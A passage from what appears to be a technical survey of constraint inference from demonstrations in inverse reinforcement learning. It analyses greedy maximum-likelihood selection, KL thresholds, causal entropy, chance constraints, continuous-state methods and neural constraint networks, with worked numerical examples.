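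This guarantee is much weaker for the likelihood than for the eliminated mass. Eliminating a mass m multiplies the probability of each demonstration by 1/(1 − m). If the best set eliminates 0.99, each demonstration becomes 100 times as probable. In the limit of many constraints, the greedy method is guaranteed to eliminate only about 63% of that mass, or 0.626, which makes each demonstration 2.7 times as probable. Ten demonstrations together become 10²⁰ times as probable under the best set, but the guarantee for the greedy set is only a factor of about 19,000. The greedy method often does better than this, but the theorem doesn't rule out a result this poor.

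The proof also doesn't work with log-likelihood in place of mass. It requires that a set never add more later than it would have added earlier. This is true of the eliminated mass, measured in the nominal model, but not of the log-likelihood. For example, closing the tunnel raises the log-likelihood by 0.28 per demonstration at the start, but by 1.31 once the bridge is closed.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the true constraints. In *Max k-coverage*, Maheshwari gives an example with one set that contains slightly more than half of the elements and two disjoint sets that contain exactly half each. When two sets can be chosen, the best solution takes the two halves and covers everything, but the greedy method starts with the larger set.

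The same thing can happen with roads. Suppose the nominal model expects 49.5% of drivers to cross a river by the north bridge, 49.5% by the south bridge and 1% by ferry, but both bridges are closed, so everyone takes the ferry. Suppose also that 51.5% of the expected trips include a gravel road, half of them on the way to each bridge, and that the ferry route has no gravel. The algorithm forbids gravel first, because this eliminates 51.5% of the expected trips, more than forbidding either bridge would. It then forbids one of the bridges. Together these constraints eliminate 75.25% of the expected trips, just above the guaranteed minimum of 74.25%. They make each demonstration about 4 times as probable, whereas forbidding both bridges would have made each one 100 times as probable.

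In practice the algorithm wouldn't stop there. The other bridge now accounts for 96% of the remaining probability, so the third step closes it and the likelihood reaches its best value after all. But Scobee and Sastry's algorithm only adds constraints, so the ban on gravel stays in C, although gravel was always allowed and the ban no longer explains anything. An agent that reuses C in another town will avoid gravel roads for no reason. Checking at the end whether each constraint is still useful would solve this particular problem, since lifting the ban on gravel would allow no additional trips while both bridges are closed.

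### What the threshold accepts

Scobee and Sastry don't fix the number of constraints in advance. They also reject a stopping rule based on the probability of the demonstrations, because this probability depends on how many demonstrations there are. They use the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model,

KL = Σ P_D(τ) log(P_D(τ) / P_C(τ)),

where P_D(τ) is the fraction of demonstrations that follow trajectory τ and P_C(τ) is its probability under the current constraints. P_D is fixed, so a constraint that eliminates a share m of the current probability reduces the divergence by its gain per demonstration, −log(1 − m). The algorithm accepts it only if

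−log(1 − m) > d, or equivalently m > 1 − exp(−d).

At d = 0.1, this is the limit of 9.5% again, however many demonstrations there are.

To see how often this would let in a false constraint, consider a candidate that is actually permitted and that the expert touches in exactly the limiting share of trajectories. Each demonstration misses it with probability exp(−d), so N independent demonstrations all miss it with probability exp(−dN). The figures in the table come from this formula, not from Scobee and Sastry's paper.

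| Threshold d | Smallest share a constraint must eliminate | Chance that 10 demonstrations miss a permitted candidate at this limit | The same for 30 demonstrations | The same for 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | practically 0 |

With ten demonstrations and d = 0.1, a permitted cell at the limit has more than a one in three chance of looking forbidden, and the algorithm searches many cells. If a room contains ten permitted cells that each lie on 10% of trajectories, ten demonstrations will miss 3.5 of them on average, and the algorithm can forbid any that they miss. With 100 demonstrations, the average falls to about 0.0003.

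The fixed penalty of 6.9 nats, which corresponds to a prior of 1 in 1,000, would work better with few demonstrations. A constraint would then have to eliminate at least 50% of the probability with 10 demonstrations, 6.7% with 100 and 0.7% with 1,000. In each case, a permitted candidate with exactly that probability would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of not appearing in any demonstration. By this standard, Scobee and Sastry's rule accepts constraints too easily with small samples and is slightly too strict with samples of 100.

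These calculations assume that the current model correctly predicts how often the expert would touch the candidate, which is often untrue early in the loop. If drivers can reach a permitted lane only by crossing a closed bridge, the nominal model predicts that many of them will use the lane. No demonstration will include the lane, however many are collected, and the algorithm may forbid it instead of the bridge.

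The rule can also stop too early. Suppose a driver has eleven routes. The model gives ten of them a probability of 9% each and the eleventh 10%, but the driver always takes the eleventh. Closing any one of the others reduces the divergence by 0.094, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm stops immediately with an empty C. Yet closing all ten would make every demonstration ten times as probable, and after 20 trips the evidence that something is wrong with those routes would be overwhelming. If the ten routes share a feature, such as a toll, and the list includes it, the algorithm finds the explanation in one step. The method therefore depends heavily on whether someone has put the right features on the list.

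Liu and colleagues describe the method with a different safeguard, a parameter α that balances the eliminated probability against the size of C. If the eliminated probability is measured in the nominal model, this penalty becomes stricter as the search goes on. When earlier constraints have removed 95% of the probability, a constraint that removes half of the rest adds only 2.5 percentage points. Under Scobee and Sastry's rule, it counts as 50%, which is closer to its effect on the likelihood.

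### The grid experiment

Scobee and Sastry's first test used the 9×9 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner. The reward is minus the distance travelled, and some cells produce a "green" or "blue" feature. The true environment contained state, action and feature constraints. Scobee and Sastry drew 100 demonstrations from the maximum-entropy model with these constraints and ran the algorithm with d = 0.1.

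The algorithm selected six constraints, first a feature, then an action and then four cells, and all six matched true constraints. This order fits the preference for broad candidates, since a feature or an action can rule out many routes at once. The algorithm did not find every true constraint, and in particular it missed the ban on moving diagonally up and left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed.

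They then varied the threshold d and the number of demonstrations, drawing ten independent sets of demonstrations for each setting. They measured the false positive rate, which they define as the proportion of selected constraints that are not true constraints. This rate rose when they lowered d and fell when they added demonstrations, as the table above suggests. More demonstrations also brought the model's predictions closer to the observed behaviour.

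With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the KL divergence could be very low while the false positive rate was high. This is a milder case of forbidding everything the expert did not do. A low divergence on the demonstrations the algorithm used is therefore poor evidence that C is right. Scobee and Sastry concluded that a threshold of d = 0.1 gave a good balance between few false positives and a low divergence.

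The test favoured the method. The simulated expert followed exactly the model that the algorithm assumes, with the same reward and β, and the true constraints were all on the list. The authors also chose the threshold on the same grid they used to report its performance. A different grid, or the same grid with distances in other units, might need a different threshold.

The false positive rate also doesn't count the constraints that the algorithm misses. An algorithm that found one true constraint out of twenty and then stopped would have a false positive rate of zero. Since a higher threshold makes the algorithm stop earlier, part of the improvement at higher thresholds may come from selecting fewer constraints. The KL divergence partly makes up for this, because it stays high if C leaves out a constraint that strongly affects behaviour, but it would not reveal the missing ban on moving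 up and left.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) found the same dependence on the number of demonstrations with a later method, which infers a probability for each constraint instead of a yes or no. The paper counts a constraint as a false positive when it doesn't exist in the true environment and its inferred probability exceeds the true one by more than a margin χ. False positives and KL divergence both fell strongly as the number of demonstrations grew. At χ = 0.2, the method almost never added false constraints, even with few demonstrations. However, this margin was chosen because it minimised the false positive rate, so the result for small samples is probably too optimistic.

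### Sixteen people and an obstacle

In the second experiment, sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal, with an obstacle on the floor between the two points. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and converted each path into a sequence of cells. They used the reward they had learned from walks through the empty space. They allowed only state constraints because they supplied no extra features and assumed that people could move in any direction.

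With d = 0.1, the algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, but the cells it found made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free cells as forbidden. Scobee and Sastry note that a lower threshold could have identified more of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more free cells as forbidden.

The missed cells hardly matter for predicting where the next person will walk between the same two points. They matter more for a robot that uses C to plan a route from elsewhere in the room, because it might approach the obstacle from a side where nothing stops it from entering the missed cells. The three false cells would only make it take a small detour. So a lower threshold may be better for a robot that must not hit anything, even though it raises the false positive rate.

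Scobee's doctoral dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), returns to the three false cells. He compared the model's predictions under the true obstacle with those under the inferred constraints. Under the inferred constraints, the model predicted that more people would walk to the left of the obstacle, which matched the volunteers better. He concluded that the algorithm had maximised the likelihood, as intended, and that something the model left out may have influenced how people walked.

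This is plausible. People may prefer to pass an obstacle on a particular side, and a reward learned in an empty room contains no such preference, so the algorithm would account for it by forbidding cells on the other side. But the comparison doesn't show that this happened, because forbidding cells that no demonstration enters always improves the fit to those demonstrations. Chance would produce the same pattern, since the floor had many cells and volunteers could miss some permitted ones. If each volunteer walked once, all sixteen would miss a given permitted cell at the limit of 9.5% with probability exp(−1.6), or 0.20. Several walks per person would lower this figure by less than the number of walks suggests, because people tend to repeat their routes.

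Recording another fifty people crossing the room could distinguish the two explanations. If the three cells stay empty, the volunteers probably did share a preference that the reward leaves out. If some of the new walkers step on those cells, the sample was too small, and the algorithm would drop them when rerun with the new recordings.

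## Random transitions and continuous states with a list of candidates

On the 9×9 grid and in the room with the obstacle, every action had one certain result. With a car on ice or a power network that depends on the wind, the same action can have different results. The exponential trajectory model can be very misleading in such cases, especially if the expert mainly wants to manage risk.

### Lucky outcomes in the trajectory model

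Suppose that an expert can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays +4 or −4 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so a sensible expert usually declines it. The trajectory model multiplies exp(R(τ)) by the probability of the transitions, which at β = 1 gives:

| Trajectory | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure reward | e¹ = 2.72 | 9.1% |
| Gamble and win | ½ × e⁴ = 27.30 | 90.9% |
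| Gamble and lose | ½ × e⁻⁴ = 0.01 | 0.03% |

The model predicts that the expert gambles 91% of the time and almost always wins. No expert can do this, because half of all gambles lose. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the error in general terms. If a transition has probability ε, no policy can produce a trajectory containing it with probability above ε, but the formula can give that trajectory any probability if its reward is high enough. In effect, the modelled agent can choose the good outcome of a coin toss in exchange for a penalty of log 2, or 0.69 units of reward. In their example, a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 or −100 with equal chance, and the model can still favour it over a longer path that reaches the reward of 1 with certainty.

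This makes a sensible refusal to gamble look like evidence that gambling is forbidden. If the expert declines five times, forbidding the gamble raises the log-likelihood by 12.0 nats, which turns a prior of 1 in 1,000 that gambling is forbidden into a posterior of 99.4%. A model in which the expert chooses before seeing the outcome predicts a refusal 73% of the time, so the gain is only 1.6 nats and the posterior is 0.5%.

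The trajectory model can also miss a real constraint. Suppose the sure reward is unavailable, so the expert always gambles. The trajectory model gives gambling a high probability even without the constraint, so forbidding the sure reward gains only 0.095 nats per demonstration, just below Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1. The correct gain is 1.31 nats.

### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solve this problem by changing which entropy the model maximises. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen so far:

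H = Σ E[−log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

Future states therefore can't influence earlier actions. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising this sum favours actions simply because their outcomes are uncertain. In the example, the coin toss adds 0.69 nats, so a model that maximised the entropy of whole trajectories would gamble 42% of the time, even if it couldn't choose how the coin lands. A model that maximised causal entropy would gamble 27% of the time. In a deterministic process the transitions have no entropy, so the two methods agree.

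Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that their distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction loss among models that predict each action from the past alone. This is a good reason to use it when nothing else is known about the expert, but it isn't evidence that people choose actions according to it.

The probabilities come from a recursion that works backwards from the end of the episode. With β absorbed into the reward, it is

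Q(s,a,t) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) U(s′,t+1)

U(s,t) = log Σ exp Q(s,a,t)

π(a|s,t) = exp(Q(s,a,t) − U(s,t)),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. This is the standard Bellman recursion for finding the best policy, except that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions. It is therefore called the soft Bellman recursion, and U is the soft value. In a deterministic process, U is the logarithm of the sum V that Scobee and Sastry's backward pass computes.

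The important difference between the recursion and the trajectory model is how they handle chance. The recursion assigns the gamble a value of 0, the average of 4 and −4, while the trajectory model assigns it log(½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴), which is 3.31.

The causal model assumes that the expert cares only about average reward. Suppose the gamble pays +8 or −4, for an average of 2, and the alternative is still the sure reward of 1. The model now predicts that the expert accepts the gamble 73% of the time. Someone who dislikes losses may decline every time, and ten refusals would count as 13.1 nats of evidence for a prohibition that doesn't exist. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry raise this concern themselves in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, which brought causal entropy to constraint inference. They suggest that future work model how people judge risk.

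### Constraints that tolerate some risk

With random transitions, an expert who avoids a state may still end up there by accident. Some recordings leave out such accidents, and Scobee and Sastry's correction for this only changes how often risky actions should appear. If an expert chooses equally often between a safe action and one with a 20% chance of a dead end, the risky action makes up 44% of the recorded choices. The correction doesn't measure how much risk the expert was willing to take.

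McPherson and colleagues use a chance constraint instead. For each constrained state x, the expert may take an action only if

P(x|s,a) ≤ ψ(x),

where ψ(x) is the tolerated probability of landing in x at the next step. At ψ = 0, the expert may not take any action that could lead to x, and at ψ = 1 the constraint has no effect. Constraints on actions remain absolute because the expert fully controls which action to take.

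A chance constraint still amounts to a set of forbidden state-action pairs, so it fits the earlier definition of C. However, a demonstration can now pass through x without contradicting the constraint, as long as an unlucky random transition took the expert there.

The limit applies only to the risk of entering a single state in a single step. At ψ = 0.25, an expert may take ten steps in a row with a 10% risk of falling into a hole each time, although the chance of falling in at least once is 65%. If a hazard covers four cells, the expert may also take an action with a 20% chance of landing in each, for a total risk of 80%. Limiting the risk of a whole hazard or a whole journey would require a different kind of constraint.

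Lowering ψ forbids more actions and never reduces the likelihood unless it rules out a demonstration. McPherson and colleagues therefore choose the lowest ψ(x) that the demonstrations allow, which is the highest probability of entering x that the expert accepted in any recorded step. If a hiker's riskiest recorded step near a cliff had a 5% chance of a fall, ψ is 0.05.

They say that this reveals the expert's risk tolerance, but the estimate is only a lower bound on that tolerance, because the hiker might have accepted a 20% risk if the route had required it. An agent that reuses the estimate will be too cautious, which is usually the safer mistake. More demonstrations can only raise the estimate.

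ψ(x) also has a floor. For every state from which the expert could reach x, the algorithm finds the action with the lowest chance of doing so, and ψ(x) must be at least the largest of these minimum risks. For example, if the safest step from a narrow ledge has a 3% chance of a fall, ψ must be at least 0.03, or the ledge would have no permitted actions. The floor is set separately for each constrained state, though, so two hazards on opposite sides of the ledge could still together forbid every action.

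### Computing all candidates in one pass

To compare candidates, McPherson and colleagues use the ratio

F(s,t) = exp(U⁺(s,t)) / exp(U(s,t)),

where U is the soft value under the current constraints and U⁺ is the soft value with one candidate added. F lies between 0 and 1. In a deterministic process, its value at the start is 1 − m, where m is the eliminated mass.

It isn't necessary to solve a new decision problem for each candidate, because F has its own recursion:

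F(s,t) = Σ π(a|s,t) × exp(Σ P(s′|s,a) log F(s′,t+1)).

The outer sum runs over the actions that the candidate allows in s, π is the policy under the current constraints, and F is 1 at the end of the episode. In the example with the sure reward, forbidding the gamble leaves one action, which has probability 0.73 under π, so F is 0.73 and the gain is −log 0.73 = 0.31.

The algorithm stores one F per candidate for each state and updates them all in the same backward pass that computes U, so it doesn't need Scobee and Sastry's separate forward pass. After each pass, it adds the candidate with the smallest F at the start state to C, and the greedy loop continues as before.

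McPherson and colleagues give the complexity of their method as O(|S|²(|S| + |A|)), the same as for Scobee and Sastry's. This seems to leave out a factor of T × |A|, where T is the number of steps, because McPherson and colleagues' loops run over every time step, state, action and next state, and update |S| + |A| candidates each time. Scobee and Sastry's forward pass has the same factor, so by this count random transitions do not require more computation. However, both methods have to list every state.

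### The test on a slippery grid

McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid where an agent can move in eight directions and tries to minimise the distance it travels. Each move has a 10% chance of slipping into one of the other seven directions at random. They generated 100 demonstrations from the causal model and set ψ to 0.25 for every true and candidate state constraint.

The first three selections raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains became much smaller after the fourth. McPherson and colleagues report that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step. At the sixth step it chose a wrong cell on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. They also mention that it missed true constraints outside this area, so "recovered" can only refer to the constraints that the demonstrations could reveal. They don't give a stopping rule for the test, and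 a user would have needed one that stopped after exactly five steps.

We can't learn much about risk tolerance from this test. An intended move succeeds 90% of the time, and each accidental direction has a probability of only 1.4%. No action has a chance between 10% and 90% of leading to a particular cell, so every ψ in that range forbids the same moves. The constraint at ψ = 0.25 just forbids steering into the cell. A better test would include actions with many levels of risk and check whether the algorithm recovers the ψ that the simulated expert used.

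McPherson and colleagues also didn't run the older trajectory model on the same demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't show how much causal entropy improves the inferred constraints, though the theoretical argument for it is strong.

### Does every demonstration rescale by F?

McPherson and colleagues write the probability of the expert's actions as the exponential of the expected reward, divided by exp(U(s₀)), where s₀ is the start state. A new constraint would then change only the denominator, and every demonstration would become 1/F(s₀) times as probable. Liu and colleagues repeat this claim in their survey. It is correct for deterministic transitions but holds only on average for random ones. The derivation below is not in either paper.

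The log-probability of the actions in one demonstration is the sum of Q − U over its steps. Leaving out the time index and discounting, this is

Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Σ (r(sₜ,aₜ) + E[U(Sₜ₊₁)|sₜ,aₜ] − U(sₜ)),

where Sₜ₊₁ is the random next state. Now add and subtract U(sₜ₊₁), the soft value of the state that the demonstration actually reached. Most of the soft values cancel. If R(τ) includes any final reward, what remains is

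R(τ) − U(s₀) + Σ (E[U(Sₜ₊₁)|sₜ,aₜ] − U(sₜ₊₁)).

The last sum measures luck, as the gap between the expected and the actual value of each next state. It has a mean of zero because the transitions follow P whatever the expert chooses. But it depends on the constraints through U, so it doesn't cancel when we compare two constraint sets. The gain from adding a candidate is therefore

−log F(s₀) + Σ (E[log F(Sₜ₊₁)|sₜ,aₜ] − log F(sₜ₊₁))

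for each demonstration, and McPherson and colleagues' ranking uses only the first term. Gleave and Toyer make the same point about learning rewards. They note that the soft values cancel only if the demonstrations follow the true transition probabilities exactly, which a finite sample may not, although they consider this a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

For example, suppose a driver takes a ferry that lands at a northern or a southern port with equal chance. Each port has a fast road and a slow road to the destination. The model predicts that the driver takes the fast road 90% of the time from the north and 80% of the time from the south, but the driver takes the slow road on every recorded trip. After ten trips, ranking by F gives a gain of 11.5 nats for closing the northern fast road and 8.0 for closing the southern one. If only three of the ten ferries landed in the north,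 the exact gains are 6.9 and 11.3 nats, which reverses the order. The ranking by F and the ranking by exact gain disagree in 38% of samples of ten trips and in 4% of samples of 100. In general, the first term grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

The error can be more serious for a false candidate. Suppose that the northern fast road is open and three trips are recorded. There is a 17% chance that no driver used the road, and three quarters of the time this happens because no ferry landed in the north. In those cases, ranking by F still assigns a gain of 3.5 nats to closing the road, although no driver had the chance to take it and the exact gain is zero. The luck term therefore averages to zero for a constraint that the expert really obeys, but not necessarily for a false candidate that survives because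 the demonstrations never tested it.

The exact gain is easy to compute because the algorithm already stores F for every state and time. It can add up E[log F(Sₜ₊₁)|sₜ,aₜ] − log F(sₜ) along each demonstration. The exact gain is probably unnecessary for 100 demonstrations on a grid with a 10% chance of slipping, but it could matter with ten demonstrations in a more random environment.

### Dividing continuous states into cells

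Angles, speeds and positions are continuous, so an algorithm can't list all their values. Stocking and colleagues discretise the dynamics by dividing the continuous space into cells, then run the existing algorithm on the resulting table. They assume deterministic dynamics and use the original trajectory model.

To find the possible transitions between cells, Stocking and colleagues start a simulation at the centre of each cell, apply each action for a fixed time Δt, and record the cell where the system ends up. They also record every candidate region that the system crosses on the way, so that the agent can't jump over a constraint between two time steps. Letting the agent move to any neighbouring cell would allow impossible movements. For example, a pendulum swinging quickly to the left can't move to the cell on its right, whatever torque the agent applies.

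They tested this on a pendulum whose state consists of its angle and angular velocity. The simulated expert had five seconds to reach a goal state with as little squared torque as possible while avoiding one forbidden region. The list contained 100 candidates in a 10×10 grid. After removing impossible tasks, they had 65 demonstrations with different starts and goals.

With a suitable Δt and tables of 100 to 1,600 cells, the true constraint ranked among the five most likely on average after nine demonstrations. The coarsest table failed at Δt = 0.2 seconds because the simulated pendulum often couldn't leave its cell in that time, so it was recorded as standing still. Going from 100 to 400 cells made the results less sensitive to Δt, but finer grids hardly improved the inference, even though they followed the true motion more closely. A rough simulation may be enough, since the method requires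 only the regions an unconstrained expert would cross.

A second test used a pendulum whose length can change, a simplified model of a person standing up from a chair. Stocking and colleagues hope to find out which joint positions patients with back pain avoid, but they tested only simulated movements. They divided the model's four-dimensional state space into 2,500 cells. After five demonstrations, the two most likely candidates closely matched the true region, which didn't line up with the candidate grid. The calculation took about five minutes on one processor core.

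Even this table has only five cells for each of the two velocities. With ten cells per dimension, four dimensions require 10,000 cells and six require a million, so the approach is limited to small systems.

### Sampling from a learned policy

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2022) avoids the table. In a deterministic process, Z(C)/Z(∅) is the share of trajectories from the unconstrained maximum-entropy model that respect C, so an observer who can generate trajectories from that model can estimate the ratio by counting.

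To generate the trajectories, they train a neural network with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The network learns a policy that maximises

E[R(τ) − (1/β) log π(τ)],

where the second term rewards the policy for keeping its behaviour varied. Policies for continuous actions usually have a bell-shaped distribution around one preferred action. Such a policy would commit to one way around an obstacle, while the maximum-entropy model should use both. Stocking and colleagues therefore let the network choose from a short list of actions and assign any probability to each. The states remain continuous.

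They then run the policy thousands of times and count how often each candidate region is entered. These slow steps don't require demonstrations, so they can be done in advance if the dynamics, the reward and the candidates are known. When a demonstration arrives, the algorithm removes the candidates that the demonstration violates and selects the highest-ranked one that remains. This is fast enough for a robot to react while it watches the demonstration.

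Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error. With 10,000 trajectories, the estimate for a given candidate has at most a 0.07% chance of being off by more than 0.02. But the bound doesn't cover errors in the learned policy. If training never finds one of two good routes, more samples from that policy won't reveal it.

Sampling also works poorly for experts who are close to optimal. Almost every unconstrained trajectory follows the best path, so there may be no samples that avoid a given region on that path. The estimated share is zero for every such region, and the algorithm can't rank them. Stocking and colleagues suggest sampling with a lower value βₛ and correcting for the expert's true value β. For each candidate, they multiply the share of samples that respect it by the average of exp((β − βₛ)R(τ)) over those samples. The correction is exact with unlimited samples, but in practice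 a few trajectories may dominate the average. For example, if β exceeds βₛ by 4, a trajectory that earns one more unit of reward than another counts about 55 times as much.

### A pendulum and a model car

Stocking and colleagues compared this method with the table method at its best settings, using the pendulum with two state dimensions. They trained a separate policy for each of the 65 goals and sampled 10,000 trajectories per task. They tested two forbidden regions. The two methods were about equally accurate for the region near the pendulum's stable resting position. Sampling was better for the other region, where the pendulum is unstable and small errors grow quickly.

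They chose β = 0.67 because it best fitted the demonstrations, but a constraint makes an expert look less rational than they are, so this value may be too low. They also ranked the candidates by their average violation probability over demonstrations with different starts and goals. Maximizing the likelihood instead means ranking them by the sum of −log(1 − m). Suppose one candidate eliminates 99% of the probability on one task and nothing on another, while a second eliminates half on both. The second has a slightly higher average, but the first raises the log-likelihood by 4.6 nats and the second by 1.4.

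In the second experiment, a person drove a 1/10-scale remote-control car along a two-lane track, trying to stay in the right lane and reach the end quickly while avoiding a marked obstacle. Stocking and colleagues modelled the car by its position, heading and speed, with nine possible actions. They chose the reward weights and a β of 200 to match how the person drove without an obstacle, which avoids the problem with β in the pendulum test. The candidate list contained 28 regions, 14 in each lane. They sampled 1,000 trajectories, discarding those that left the track or didn't reach the goal.

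They collected seven demonstrations and made a separate inference from each. In three cases the algorithm selected the region that best matched the obstacle, and in the other four it selected a neighbouring region, because the driver had turned earlier than necessary. This is a good result for a single demonstration, but the task was fairly easy because the road was simple, the candidates were large, and the unconstrained model gave a high probability to the car staying in the right lane.

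Using all seven demonstrations together would probably have corrected the four errors. The ranking is fixed in advance, so the neighbouring region must rank above the matching one, and the algorithm must have skipped it in the other three cases because the car drove through it. Together, the demonstrations would therefore rule out the neighbouring region and leave the matching region at the top, as long as no car touched the matching region.

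Sampling can't be used unchanged when transitions are random. In the ferry example, closing the northern fast road leaves 55% of unconstrained trips possible, since half of the ferries land in the south and a tenth of the northern drivers take the slow road anyway. But F at the start is exp(½ log 0.1), or 0.32, so counting the remaining trips would give an expected gain of 0.60 nats per demonstration instead of 1.15. An observer with a random simulator would need to estimate the soft values instead, as later methods do when they combine causal entropy with neural networks.

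## Neural constraint networks trained in alternation with a policy

The methods described so far choose constraints from a list that someone has to draw up. A hundred regions may be enough for a pendulum with two state variables, but a simulated four-legged robot can have 113 variables. Dividing each into just two intervals would produce a list of about 10³⁴ regions. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021, Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that gives every state-action pair a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more likely. Most later methods still start from this design, though almost every part of it has since been changed.

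### From an indicator to a network

In the likelihood of a constraint set, an indicator equals 1 for a trajectory that avoids every pair in C and 0 for any other. This indicator is the product of one indicator per step. Anwar and colleagues replace each factor with the output of a constraint network ζ:

ζ(τ) = ζ(s₁,a₁) × … × ζ(s_T,a_T).

The model then gives a trajectory the probability exp(βR(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z(ζ), where Z(ζ) is the sum (or, for continuous trajectories, the integral) of exp(βR(τ)) ζ(τ). The average log-likelihood of the N demonstrations is

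L = (1/N) Σ [βR(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − log Z(ζ).

This is a smooth function of the network's parameters, so gradient ascent can increase it. If the network wrongly bans gravel roads, further training can also raise its value for gravel again, whereas Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm can't remove a ban after adding it. But ζ takes only one state and one action as input, so it can't express a rule such as "don't enter the kitchen after walking through mud" unless the state records the mud.

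The network's last layer is a sigmoid, which keeps its output strictly between 0 and 1, so no state-action pair is ever completely forbidden. Since exp(βR(τ)) ζ(τ) equals exp(βR(τ) + Σ log ζ(sₜ,aₜ)), a network value below 1 has the same effect as subtracting a penalty of −log ζ(s,a)/β from the reward. At β = 1, a value of 0.5 is a penalty of 0.69 and a value of 0.01 is a penalty of 4.6. The network therefore penalizes state-action pairs rather than prohibiting them, at least until its values get very close to 0.

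Multiplying over many steps also magnifies small differences in ζ. If ζ is 0.99 at every step of a 1,000-step trajectory, then ζ(τ) is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. This factor cancels in Z if all trajectories have the same value. But if another trajectory has 0.999 at every step, its ζ(τ) is 0.37. With equal rewards, that trajectory is about 8,500 times as probable under the model, although someone who inspected the network would probably say that it allows both.

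*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) criticises the product for two reasons. It is too strict, because a single step outside the demonstrated behaviour can make a whole trajectory look unsafe. It can also be too lenient, because a trajectory with a high reward can look promising even when the network gives some of its steps only about 0.5. Both criticisms are correct. At β = 1, a thousand steps at 0.99 offset about 10 units of reward, while one step at 0.5 offsets only 0.69. How much the network's outputs matter relative to the reward therefore depends on the length of the episode and the units of the reward, and a designer is unlikely to have chosen either with this in mind.

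### The gradient

The rewards of the demonstrations don't depend on the network, so they disappear from the gradient. The gradient of log Z(ζ) is the integral of exp(βR(τ)) ∇ζ(τ), divided by Z(ζ). Replacing ∇ζ(τ) with ζ(τ) ∇log ζ(τ) turns this into an average over the model's own trajectories. The result is

∇L = (1/N) Σ ∇log ζ(τᵢ) − E[∇log ζ(τ)],

where the expectation is over trajectories with probability proportional to exp(βR(τ)) ζ(τ). The first term raises ζ where the expert went, and the second lowers it where the model expects the expert to go. Training stops changing the network when the two averages match. On a poster about the paper, Anwar and colleagues describe this loosely as matching the average soft cost of the expert and the agent.

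The earlier driver always chooses a route with reward −6 over one with reward −4. Suppose ζ is 1 everywhere except at one step on the better route, where it is z. The first term of the gradient with respect to log z is 0, because the driver never takes that step. The second is the model's probability of the better route, which at β = 1 is 0.88 when z = 1, 0.42 when z = 0.1 and 0.07 when z = 0.01. Training therefore lowers z, but the gradient shrinks as z falls. At z = 0.01, the log-likelihood has increased by 2.06 nats per trip, out of the 2.13 that a complete ban would give. Lowering z further would barely improve the fit to the demonstrations, so an agent that later finds a reward of 10 behind the same step might still take that step if it treated −log z as an ordinary penalty.

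### Training a policy to supply the second term

The first average only requires the demonstrations. For the second, Anwar and colleagues train a policy in the simulator and sample trajectories from it. The policy has to respect the current network, so this is a constrained policy optimisation problem, with 1 − ζ as the cost. They solve

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E[R(τ)] + H(π)/β − λ (E[cost] − α),

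where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, α is a small budget and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on cost. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves the policy at the current price. If the expected cost is above the budget, the price rises, and if it is below, the price falls. They take this procedure from earlier work by Tessler and colleagues.

Unlike Stocking and colleagues, who sample from a single unconstrained policy, Anwar and colleagues keep retraining the policy as the constraints change. This is much slower but can find constraints that sampling from an unconstrained policy would miss. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a grid. The first policy takes the direct path to the goal, which the expert never uses, so the observer infers that this path is blocked. The second policy takes the next-best path, which the expert doesn't use either, so the observer infers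 that it is blocked too. This continues until the policy behaves like the expert. The greedy algorithm recalculates after each new constraint for the same reason.

### What the regulariser can and can't do

To stop the network from forbidding everything the expert didn't do, Anwar and colleagues use the size penalty described earlier, a regulariser of the form

−δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|,

summed over the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories. The weight δ is below 1, and in the experiments it is 0.5 or 0.6. They say that it encourages the network to choose the smallest number of constraints that explains the data.

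If the regulariser averages over each set of trajectories, as the gradient does, it can slow but not stop the prohibition of a region that the policy visits and the expert doesn't. For each of the policy's trajectories, the likelihood pushes log ζ(τ) down with a strength of 1, and the regulariser pushes it up with a strength of δζ(τ), which is always smaller. The regulariser matters most where the policy and the expert go equally often. There the two terms of the likelihood gradient cancel, and the regulariser moves ζ towards 1. This is useful because the likelihood alone doesn't favour 1 over 0.6 in those places.

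On long trajectories even this effect can disappear. If ζ is 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps, the regulariser's strength at δ = 0.5 is only 0.00002. Penalising the average of 1 − ζ(s,a) over single steps would avoid this.

### Reusing old trajectories

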